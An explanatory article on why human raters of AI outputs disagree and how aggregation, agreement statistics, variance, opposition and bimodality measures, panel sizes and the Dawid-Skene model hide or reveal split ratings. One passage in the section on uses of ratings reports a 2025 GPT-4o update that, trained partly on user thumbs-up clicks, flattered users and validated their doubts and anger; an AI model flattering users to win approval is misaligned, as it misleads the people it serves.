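# When human raters split: reading high-variance ratings of AI outputs

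## How human ratings become ground truth

Developers of AI systems rely on human raters wherever no answer key exists. A computer can check a sum or run a program against a set of tests. No such test exists for whether a reply to a worried patient is safe, or which of two slide decks a client would prefer, so people rate the output. Usually several people rate the same output and someone combines their ratings. The result serves as ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct when a system is scored.

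An item is what a person rates, normally a prompt, an AI output and the criterion to apply. Raters agree on many items but give clearly different ratings on others. These split items are awkward to handle, partly because the usual ways of turning ratings into ground truth remove the disagreement before anyone looks at it.

### Who rates, and in what format

AI companies buy much of this rating work through vendors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, contains comparisons of chatbot replies by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and programming questions went to people who had worked as software engineers. Anthropic buys similar labour. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-comparison site ConductAtlas, mentions workers on data platforms who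 choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the model adversarially.

Experts cost more and work slowly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupation compare finished pieces of work without telling them who or what had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At the other extreme, unpaid visitors to the public website LMArena enter their own prompt, see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one.

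The oldest format is the scale, on which a rater gives each output one number, often from 1 to 5. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages this way, on eight separate qualities.

A second format breaks quality into criteria, each a specific statement about the output that the rater marks as met or not met. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, uses this format. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of those combinations.

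In the pairwise format, the rater sees two outputs and says which is better. HelpSteer3-Preference also records the strength of the preference, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) with no zero. An annotator who finds the two equally good must either favor one or declare that neither reply is valid. LMArena allows ties. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the usual argument for pairwise rating, that comparing two things is mentally easier than scoring one, so raters often agree more.

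That advantage is real, but it can be small compared with the effect of a precise criterion. GDPval's experts agreed with one another on 71% of their comparisons. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark that also covers professional work, three experts marked pass/fail criteria that each state the expected value, tolerance or property outright, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, and the second covers only the more heavily weighted criteria, so precision may not explain the whole gap. Still, checking whether a spreadsheet contains a given number leaves much less room for opinion than choosing the better spreadsheet.

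Most of these formats are forced choices, in which the rater must pick exactly one rating and cannot answer "it depends on who is asking." Some projects also collect reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference required 10 to 50 words of justification with every choice, but these justifications are not used to calculate the label.

### What the ratings are for

The most visible use of human ratings is to score models. LMArena turns its votes into a public leaderboard, and GDPval turns expert comparisons into win rates. In 2025, GDPval's experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of that round, to be at least as good as a human professional's.

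Ratings also shape the systems being rated. Developers use them to train a reward model, which learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Ordinary users can supply some of these ratings without thinking of themselves as raters. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal for an update of GPT‑4o. The updated model flattered its users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the failure to several changes acting together and concedes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Users in the small trial before launch had sincerely liked the model, but their ratings did not measure what OpenAI wanted.

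The third use has grown with the volume of AI output. Human rating is too slow to keep up, so researchers have a model grade the output and use people to check the model. People and the model rate the same sample, and the researchers compare how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. For MKA, the corresponding rates were 96.2% and 99.8%.

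A modest number of human ratings can be used this way to justify many more automated ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, checked GPT‑4.1 as a grader against 6,200 physician grades from HealthBench. GPT‑4.1 scored 0.707 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and has a maximum of 1, which matched the figure HealthBench's makers had reported. It then graded 3,474 summaries on 41,180 criteria. The physician grades covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, while about 35,000 of the criteria GPT‑4.1 later applied were each specific to one conversation. The check therefore supports most of the later grades only if skill on the general criteria carries over to the specific ones.

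### From several ratings to one label

All three uses are simplest when each item has a single right answer, so researchers combine each item's ratings into one gold label.

Majority vote is the standard method for categories. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) mentions panels of five raters for two well-known language-understanding datasets and ten for Perspective, a tool that scores online comments. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a variant in which some teams give more weight to raters they estimate to be more reliable. A vote discards the margin, so a comment that six raters in ten would remove gets the same label as one that all ten would remove, and a classifier loses the same credit for missing either. Treating the majority label as the truth also requires assumptions about the raters and the question. With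 two raters, the median number in HealthBench, a split has no majority.

Ratings on a scale are usually averaged. The mean keeps some information about the strength of raters' judgments but loses the share of raters who gave each rating. A middling average can come from ten raters who all chose the middle of the scale, or from five who chose the top and five who chose the bottom. Jafari and colleagues found consistent gaps in the same direction between their three psychiatrists, of up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale, and interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was following a coherent clinical approach. They call the averaged labels "arithmetic compromises", which seems fair because the average doesn't correspond to an approach that any of the three would defend.

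Teams often filter ratings before averaging them. HelpSteer3-Preference gathered three to five ratings per pair and kept the three that were closest together. If those three differed by more than two points, the pair was excluded from the dataset. Otherwise, their mean, rounded to a whole number, became the label. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, −2, +2 and +3. The three closest ratings are −3, −2 and −2, and their mean rounds to −2. The dataset then records that the first reply is better and omits the ratings of the two annotators who preferred the second. Wang and colleagues say they excluded pairs with large disagreements because the task was overly subjective or annotators had missed something important, but the rule does not distinguish between these two very different problems.

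Adjudication sends disputed items to another person, often a more qualified one, whose decision is final. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Its first readers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections for factual errors. They disagreed on 402 of 1,741 passages and unanimously marked only six as wrong. Medical experts then reviewed 834 suspicious passages, many of which only an automated judge had flagged. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first reader and an expert, the expert saw an error that the first reader had passed. A majority vote would probably have missed most of those errors. But the experts also disagreed with each other on 22 of the 114 passages that two of them reviewed. Most adjudicated items go to only one adjudicator, so this kind of disagreement goes unnoticed.

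A soft label keeps the whole rating distribution, such as 60% "remove" and 40% "keep", instead of choosing a single rating. It records how the raters split but not why.

### Measures of agreement

Dataset papers commonly report how far their raters agreed, and four measures dominate. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the definitions.

- Percent agreement is the share of items on which raters gave the same rating. With more than two raters, researchers usually average over all pairs.
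- Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects this for luck. It is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected if each rater had handed out the same mix of ratings at random; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels.
- Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead: 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with any number of raters, with gaps in the data and with ordered scales, where 1 against 5 can count for more than 4 against 5.
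- The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error.

Jafari and colleagues report intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.09 and 0.30, so at most about 30% of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores came from differences between the replies.

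Correcting for chance can greatly change how much agreement raters appear to show. Cecil and Freedman's paired medical experts agreed on 92 of 114 passages, or 81%, but 202 of their 228 individual ratings were "error". Two ratings drawn at random from that pool would differ 20.3% of the time. The experts differed 19.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.193/0.203, or about 0.05. When almost every item belongs to one category, randomly drawn ratings rarely differ, so a few disagreements are enough to push alpha towards zero, even if the raters aren't guessing.

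Filtering distorts the figures in the other direction. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the removal of outlying ratings and disputed pairs, so the figure is poor evidence of how often people disagreed before the removal. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues more broadly that agreement targets give teams an incentive to delete dissenting labels. The review's word, "requires", is too strong because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, though deleting labels is quicker.

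Even a sound agreement coefficient describes only the dataset as a whole. Suppose two invented datasets each have 100 yes/no items, with ten raters per item. In the first, every item splits nine to one, with a yes majority on half the items and a no majority on the other half. In the second, 64 items are unanimous, half yes and half no, and the other 36 split five to five. Both datasets have 80% agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6 and, to two decimals, the same Krippendorff's alpha. Reminding the raters to concentrate may be enough to fix the first dataset, but over a third of the items in the second have no majority label. Even knowing which items split would not explain why the raters disagreed on them.

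Researchers sometimes attribute a model's errors to ambiguous items without ruling out other causes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with 71.4% pairwise agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. A trained model matched the human preferences 65.68% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling and attributes most of the model's remaining error to ambiguous items. That may well be right, but the agreement figures cannot establish it. Tired experts could produce the same agreement rate, and the model could be failing on pairs where all three experts agreed.

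### Ibuprofen for a headache

In a hypothetical example, a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and the assistant says yes. Ten raters score the answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Five picture a healthy adult and give 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5. The other five picture someone with kidney disease, for whom ibuprofen can be dangerous, and give 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1.

The mean is 3, a score nobody gave. Voting produces a tie, with four raters choosing 5 and four choosing 1. Counting every score of 4 or more as "correct" also produces a tie, five against five. A rule that keeps the three closest ratings could keep three 5s or three 1s, since both sets agree perfectly. An adjudicator would choose a score by picturing one patient or the other.

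Ten raters is also a generous number. Three raters drawn at random from these ten would always have produced a majority, which would have called the answer good half the time and bad the other half. In one such panel out of six, all three raters would have agreed, and the item would have looked uncontroversial.

The dataset's maintainer sees the ten ratings but not the patients the raters imagined, so they can't tell from the ratings alone whether the item is bad, difficult, or one that both groups rated correctly.

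## What variance and two-peaked ratings show

A maintainer looking for split items usually starts with the variance of each item's ratings, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Variance is 0 when all the raters agree and grows as their ratings move apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, it reaches its maximum of 4 when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. The ten ratings of the ibuprofen answer have a variance of 3.4, which is close to that maximum.

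That is the population variance. Researchers who treat their raters as a sample from a larger group instead divide the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of raters minus one, which makes the variance 25% larger for a panel of five.

Variance measures how spread out the ratings are but does not show the shape of their distribution. Suppose eight raters give one item 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and eight others give a second item 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Both items have a mean of 3. On the first, every rating is one point from the mean, so the squared differences add up to 8. On the second, six ratings equal the mean and the other two contribute 4 each, for the same total. Both population variances are therefore 1, but only the first item is a split, because six of the eight raters agree exactly on the second.

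Variance can rank a less divided panel as more divided. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people score the closeness in meaning of two sentences, gives three sets of five scores that all average 3.0. The first is five 3s, the second is a 1 and four 3.5s, and the third is 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3. The second set has a variance of 1.0 because of one dissenter, while the third has a variance of 0.8 even though its panel is split. Variance squares each score's distance from the mean, so one distant score can count for more than several moderately distant ones.

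### Averages in the middle of the scale

A scale with fixed ends also limits how large the variance can be for a given mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of an item with mean rating m can't be larger than (m − 1)(5 − m). This is because (r − 1)(5 − r) is never negative for any rating r, and its average over the item's raters equals (m − 1)(5 − m) minus the variance. The limit is 4 for a mean of 3, 1.75 for a mean of 4.5 and 0.76 for a mean of 4.8.

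Suppose 19 of 20 raters give a medical answer 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the other notices a dangerous dose and gives it 1. The mean is 4.8 and the variance is 0.76, the highest possible for that mean. A filter that flags items with a variance of 1 or more would miss this item and every other item with a mean above 4.73 or below 1.27.

Ratings that average 3 on a 1-to-5 scale can have any variance from 0 to 4, so readers need to check the distribution before interpreting a mid-scale average as "average quality".

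Dividing each variance by its limit makes items with different means easier to compare, but it overcorrects. The medical answer with one dissenter in 20 would have a ratio of 1, the same as an item on which half the raters chose 1 and half chose 5. The two eight-rater items would still tie at 0.25.

Real ratings show the same pattern. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, note that raters in a Stanford dataset of social media comments agree more on comments they place at either extreme, "not toxic" or "extremely toxic". The scale itself produces some of this agreement. A rater who finds a comment vile and one who finds it the worst they have ever read both have to choose "extremely toxic", because it is the highest rating. Homan and colleagues include this effect in their simulations by assuming that a continuous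 opinion lies behind each rating and that any opinion beyond the end of the scale is recorded in the end category.

### An index of opposition

A measure meant for split items should respond to raters on opposite sides and ignore a few strays around a consensus. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose one that they call the opposition index:

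2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

P_low is the share of raters who chose the low end of the scale, P_mid the share who chose the middle, and P_high the share who chose the high end. On a five-point scale, the two lowest ratings count as low and the two highest as high. The index runs from 0, when at least one end has no ratings, to 1, when half the raters choose each end.

For the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, each end has a share of 0.5 and the middle is empty, so the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. For 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, each end has a share of 0.125 and the middle has 0.75, so the index is 2 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The index therefore distinguishes these two items even though they have the same variance.

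It does so by ignoring how far apart the camps are. The ibuprofen ratings also score 1, although the camps there are almost four points apart, compared with two points for the 2s and 4s. The index also doesn't require two peaks. If two of ten raters choose each of the five ratings, the index is 0.64, exactly what 2, 4, 2, 4, 3 would get. And if half the raters choose 3 and half choose 5, the distribution has two clear peaks but the index is 0, since nobody is at the low end. Variance and the index each capture some of what the other misses, so it makes sense to compute both, and to look at the ratings themselves when either is high.

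Zhang and Çöltekin give the example of a comment condemning men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. This is the highest value possible with five raters, because they cannot split evenly.

### Tests for two peaks

Statisticians have older tools for deciding whether a distribution is bimodal, meaning that it has two separate peaks. The simplest is the bimodality coefficient. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula as

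BC = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where n is the number of ratings, s is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k is their excess kurtosis (how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve). Two clumps with nothing between them have a strongly negative k, which shrinks the denominator and raises the coefficient. The usual benchmark is 5/9, or about 0.555, the value for a completely flat distribution. Anything higher suggests two peaks.

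Lopsidedness also raises the coefficient, which causes false alarms. Pfister and colleagues drew up four invented distributions of 100 values each. One with a single peak and a long tail passed the benchmark and even scored higher than a similar distribution with two visible peaks. Ratings of a good chatbot often have this shape, with most at the top of the scale and a thin tail below. The coefficient also has no significance test, because nobody can derive its probability distribution.

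The coefficient does not work with few raters. The item with four 2s and four 4s scores 0.476, below the benchmark, although eight ratings could not be more evenly divided. An even split needs at least ten raters to pass, and with ten it scores 0.566. Five ratings can never reach the benchmark. Their highest possible score is 0.46, when four raters agree and one dissents, while a three–two split scores just 0.29. These low scores result from the term that corrects for sample size, which approaches 3 in large samples but equals 8 for five ratings, where it dominates the denominator.

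Pfister and colleagues suggest Hartigan's dip test as the alternative. It uses the cumulative distribution, the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale. The test finds the one-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to that of the ratings, and the "dip" is the largest gap between the two curves. The software judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution. *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* explains that the flat distribution serves as the comparison because it is a borderline case, and large samples from it probably have larger dips than large samples from any other one-peaked distribution.

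Maechler's manual, *Package {diptest}*, specifies that those random samples come from a continuous range, so no two values in them are equal. Ratings on a five-point scale are full of ties. If five raters give 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the dip is 0.2, the largest possible for five values, and samples without ties never reach it. The test therefore returns a p-value of zero, which indicates two peaks, even though the raters differ by at most one point. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 give the same result, because stretching the scale does not change the dip.

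For panels of about five, Zhang and Çöltekin reject the bimodality coefficient and tests that fit a blend of several curves to the ratings, saying the results are unstable and lack statistical power. Adding raters does not fix the dip test's trouble with ties. The test treats the pile of ratings at each whole number as a separate peak, so with hundreds of raters it would find several peaks in almost any set of whole-number ratings. It suits fine-grained scores from dozens of people, which few rating projects collect.

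Wang, Tao and colleagues had annotators score the similarity of Chinese sentence pairs from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed, and 19 people scored each of the 6,051 most disputed pairs. They then fitted each pair's scores with a blend of bell curves. On 2,000 pairs held back for testing, a blend usually fitted better than a single curve, but only 11.3% of the pairs had a second curve that carried at least a fifth of the weight. The great majority of disputed pairs had one broad peak. Raters may well divide more sharply over safety or offensiveness, which are more contentious than sentence similarity, but this result is a reason not to read high variance as a sign of two camps.

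### What small panels hide

All these measures describe the raters who took part. The maintainer usually wants to know about everyone who could have taken part, and three or five raters are a poor guide to that larger group. If each rater independently has an equal chance of answering yes or no on an item, three raters will all say yes with probability 1/8 and all say no with probability 1/8. With three raters, an evenly divided item will therefore look unanimous 25% of the time.

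Majorities are shaky as well. If 60% of the population favours one answer, a five-person panel picks the other whenever two or fewer of its members belong to that 60%. The chance of this is 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230, or about 32%. The same arithmetic for other panel sizes, with raters drawn independently, gives these figures:

| Raters | 50–50 item looks unanimous | 80–20 item looks unanimous | Majority picks the less popular answer on a 60–40 item |
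|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 32% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 13% | 27% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 4% | 21% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 15% |

Five raters will usually reveal disagreement on an item that splits people evenly, but they are much more likely to miss a minority of one in five. The last column falls slowly, and even with 25 raters, the majority favors the less common view on a 60–40 item about one time in seven. Any filter that removes items with visible disagreement will also keep items whose raters agreed only by chance.

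The physicians who graded HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations they judged, and the median panel had two members. If every panel had had exactly two, that figure could mean that physicians were equally likely to judge either way on 45% of the combinations and would all agree on the rest, or that about 13% of physicians would dissent on each combination. Two ratings per item aren't enough to distinguish these very different datasets.

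Small panels limit soft labels too. With three raters, the share who say yes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the soft label for an evenly divided item is always off by about 17 percentage points or more.

The number of raters needed depends on the item. Wang, Tao and colleagues took 100 clear sentence pairs and 100 disputed ones that each already had four scores, then added 15 annotators one at a time. The first four scores gave an adequate picture of the clear pairs, but the mean and spread for the disputed pairs kept changing until about 15 people had scored them.

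Small panels can also exaggerate disagreement, particularly when they are used to pick out disputed items. Wang, Tao and colleagues classed a pair as disputed if the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of its first four scores was above 0.5. Those pairs had an average standard deviation of 0.76, which fell to 0.42 when 15 new annotators scored them. The new annotators may have had more similar habits, but part of the drop was bound to happen, because picking the items on which four people disagree most also picks those where chance inflated the disagreement. Even so, 87% of the disputed pairs still had a larger spread in the second round than the average clear pair. A maintainer who finds a split among four raters would do well to collect fresh ratings before drawing conclusions from it.

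### Predicting disagreement from the text

A team could spend less on extra raters if it knew in advance which items needed them. Zhang and Çöltekin tested whether an item's text alone can predict how much raters will disagree about it. They used three English datasets: about 35,800 posts rated for offensiveness by four people on average, 5,990 rated for hate speech by about 11, and 106,000 comments rated for toxicity, mostly by five. A pre-trained sentence encoder turned each text into numbers, and a small network learned to predict either the variance directly or the whole rating distribution, from which the variance can be calculated.

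The predictions had some value. Their rank correlation with the observed variance, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, was 0.29 to 0.31 for toxicity, 0.34 to 0.39 for offensiveness, and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech. The hate speech dataset also had the most raters per item. Its higher correlation would make sense if chance makes the variance observed in small panels less reliable and so harder to predict, but the three datasets also differ in other ways.

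On toxicity, the models also reached an F1 score of about 0.92 at detecting whether an item had any disagreement. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of cases found.) This is no better than a program that always answers "disagreement", which would also score about 0.92 because around 85% of the items had some disagreement.

Opposition was harder to predict than variance. The models could distinguish items with no opposition from items with a moderate amount, but they predicted about 0.4 for items whose true index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin offer three explanations: strongly opposed items were rare in the training data, a few stray ratings can inflate the index in a small panel, and some opposition comes from the raters' own politics and experience, which the text does not contain. They used a small encoder, and a stronger model might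 cope better with the shortage of strongly opposed examples, but it could do little about the other two problems without more ratings per item or information about the raters. For now, text-based prediction could help a team decide where to send extra raters, but it would miss many of the sharpest splits.

### More items or more raters

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting a few ratings on each of many items and many ratings on each of a few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) explores that choice with a simulator that generates ratings following the patterns of a real dataset. The simulator then creates two models: model A answers just as the human raters do, and model B does the same with some noise added. Since A is better by construction, a good benchmark should detect the difference. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100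 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and recorded when the difference became statistically significant (p below 0.05).

The simulations use four datasets. The Stanford Toxicity dataset has 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each answering several questions.

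The answer depended mostly on how the benchmark scored the models. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures the distance between the full distributions of the model's answers and the raters' answers. If raters divide 60–40 and a model's answers divide 90–10 in the same direction, the model gets full marks for accuracy, but the total variation is 0.3. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result and, in brackets, the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

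| Dataset | Possible answers | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were usually best, because wrong majorities on single items tend to cancel out over many items. The exception was the question with 12 possible answers, where a single rating is a poor guide to the most common answer. Total variation needed dozens of ratings per item or more, since one rating gives almost no information about a distribution. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the customary one to five raters are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary to capture the range of opinion, and that about 1,000 ratings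 in total can be enough if a team divides them well.

The first two points are persuasive for anyone who wants to score models against distributions. The third needs care. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item covers one tweet. That works in a simulation where model B is slightly worse everywhere, but real models fail on particular topics and kinds of request, and a benchmark of eight items would miss most of those failures. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the criterion. When Pandita, Korn and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, total variation did best with one to eight ratings per item. They have not checked their results against newly collected ratings, which would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

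The simulation also assumed that ratings of different items are independent. In practice the same people rate many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. This harshness averages out only with more raters, not with more items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the exercise with real raters they could track across items. On DICES, where everyone rated every item, they compared drawing new raters for each item with using one panel throughout. On Toxicity, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, they compared drawing raters separately for each comment with keeping each batch's raters together.

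Tracking the raters made significant results harder to reach. With mean absolute error, another measure that compares distributions, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The researchers tested no more than 100 ratings per item, so the best number for DICES may be higher. For accuracy on Toxicity, the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, although one rating per item was still best.

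Those figures come from a comparison in which noise altered 30% of model B's answers. When the researchers reduced this to 20%, accuracy on DICES did not reach significance even with 50,000 ratings from a shared panel. Separate draws for each item had needed 25,000. A budget of 1,000 ratings is therefore realistic only when the models differ fairly widely or the measure is sensitive.

By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that, for machine translation, one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators who marked errors in the translations, then simulated repeated studies to see how often a second study would confirm the significant differences found by the first. No document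 had more than three ratings, so they could not test the large panels that did well in the Google simulations.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average score, a goal much closer to accuracy than to matching a distribution. They also recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater, so that a harsh rater is harsh on every system and the comparison stays fair. Doing so roughly doubled the stability of their English–German rankings compared with assigning translations freely. One rating per item can therefore be the best way to rank systems, but it doesn't show the maintainer which items would have split raters.

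## Rater error and inconsistency

When a split survives a fresh round of ratings, the maintainer may suspect rater error. Raters do misread prompts, click the wrong button and lose concentration. But a rating isn't wrong merely because few people share it, so a workable definition of an error is a rating that the rater would withdraw on reflection. Someone who gave a good answer a 1 because they had the scale upside down would take it back as soon as they noticed. But a rater who gave the ibuprofen answer a 1 because they were thinking of kidney disease would probably defend that rating, which makes it a considered minority view.

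This definition suits questions of judgment better than questions of fact, because a rater who is sincerely mistaken about a safe dose will stand by the mistake. Researchers also use "error" in other ways. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, apply the term "systematic error" to disagreement caused by an ambiguous task, even if no rater made a mistake.

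### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Raters' scores for the same item can differ for three reasons. Level noise is a rater's steady leniency or severity, as when one rater scores half a point lower than everyone else on average. Pattern noise is a rater's particular reaction to an item, beyond their usual leniency or severity. For example, a lenient rater may be harsh on any reply that jokes about illness. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's scores for the same item at different times, perhaps because they were tired or had just read something much worse.

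To measure level noise, a team needs several raters to score the same large set of items so that it can compare their averages. To measure occasion noise, it needs the same rater to score the same item at least twice, with enough time in between to forget the first score. Pattern noise is the variation left after accounting for the other two, so measuring it takes both kinds of repetition.

Suppose different raters' scores for the same item have an average variance of 1.0. The raters' averages over several hundred shared items have a variance of 0.3, which is the level noise. The raters then score some items again, and the average squared difference between their first and second scores is 0.8. Both scores contain occasion noise, so its variance is half of that, 0.4. This leaves 0.3 for pattern noise. Without the second scores, the team would know only that pattern and occasion noise totaled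 0.7.

"Noise" is a misleading name for some of this variation. If five raters picture a kidney patient every time they see the ibuprofen item, their low scores count as pattern noise even though they aren't random. Occasion noise isn't always caused by carelessness, either. A rater who pictures a healthy adult on Monday and a kidney patient on Thursday will give a 5 and then a 1, and each score fits the patient they had in mind.

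Checking raters' consistency with repeat ratings is fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a critique of training chatbots on human ratings, suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five raters each give 2,000 ratings at $0.50 per rating, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but someone who rates only 100 items would repeat just 5 to 8 at that rate. Even 20 repeats measure consistency only roughly, since a rater who matches their own earlier ratings 80% of the time in the long run could easily match anywhere from 13 to 19 of them.

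### Estimating reliability from agreement

Teams without repeat ratings can still estimate each rater's reliability from how the raters agree with one another. The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when several observers record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the right answer. Crowdsourcing teams still use their model, and Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents a ready-made version.

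The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody can see. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that this rater will answer k when the true label is c. A yes/no task needs a two-by-two table, which allows for a rater who rarely misses a true "yes" but often says yes when the truth is "no". The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually the share of votes for each answer.
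2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each rater's confusion matrix. If an item is 70% likely to be a "yes", it counts as 0.7 of a "yes" item and 0.3 of a "no" item. The same step gives the overall share of items with each true label.
3. Treat the matrices as correct and work out each item's label again. The probability of label c is proportional to c's overall share multiplied by the probability, for each rater in turn, of the answer that rater gave if c were true.
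4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This alternation is the expectation–maximisation, or EM, algorithm of the paper's title. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

One application of step 3 shows the benefit over a majority vote. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote yes, no and no. The probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no". The posterior probability of "yes", meaning its probability given the votes, is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, whereas a majority vote would choose "no" because it weights all three raters equally.

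Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' mistakes are independent given the true label, which they aren't when raters share an unstated assumption. Suppose ten careful raters answer 100 yes/no questions about whether a medicine is safe. Seven always picture a healthy adult, and three always picture a kidney patient. For 60 of the questions, the answer is the same for both patients, so all ten raters agree, with 30 yeses and 30 noes. On the other 40, the seven say yes and the three say no.

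The vote shares start each of those 40 questions at 70% "yes". The first pass through step 2 then estimates that the seven raters recognise 100% of "yes" items and the other three only 52%. Step 3 turns these figures into a 99.9% probability that the answer to each disputed question is "yes". On the next pass, the three raters seem to recognise only 43% of the true yeses, which is worse than guessing. None of the raters made a mistake, but the model treated agreement with the majority as reliability. A team that trusted its output would dismiss three good raters and record near-certainty on 40 questions that have no single answer.

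In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same weakness in a larger simulation. They split 150 simulated raters 80–20 into two groups and gave them 500 items, each with two possible answers. The groups held different true opinions on some items, and each item received five ratings. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods, including majority vote, stayed accurate about the larger group's opinion but became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's.

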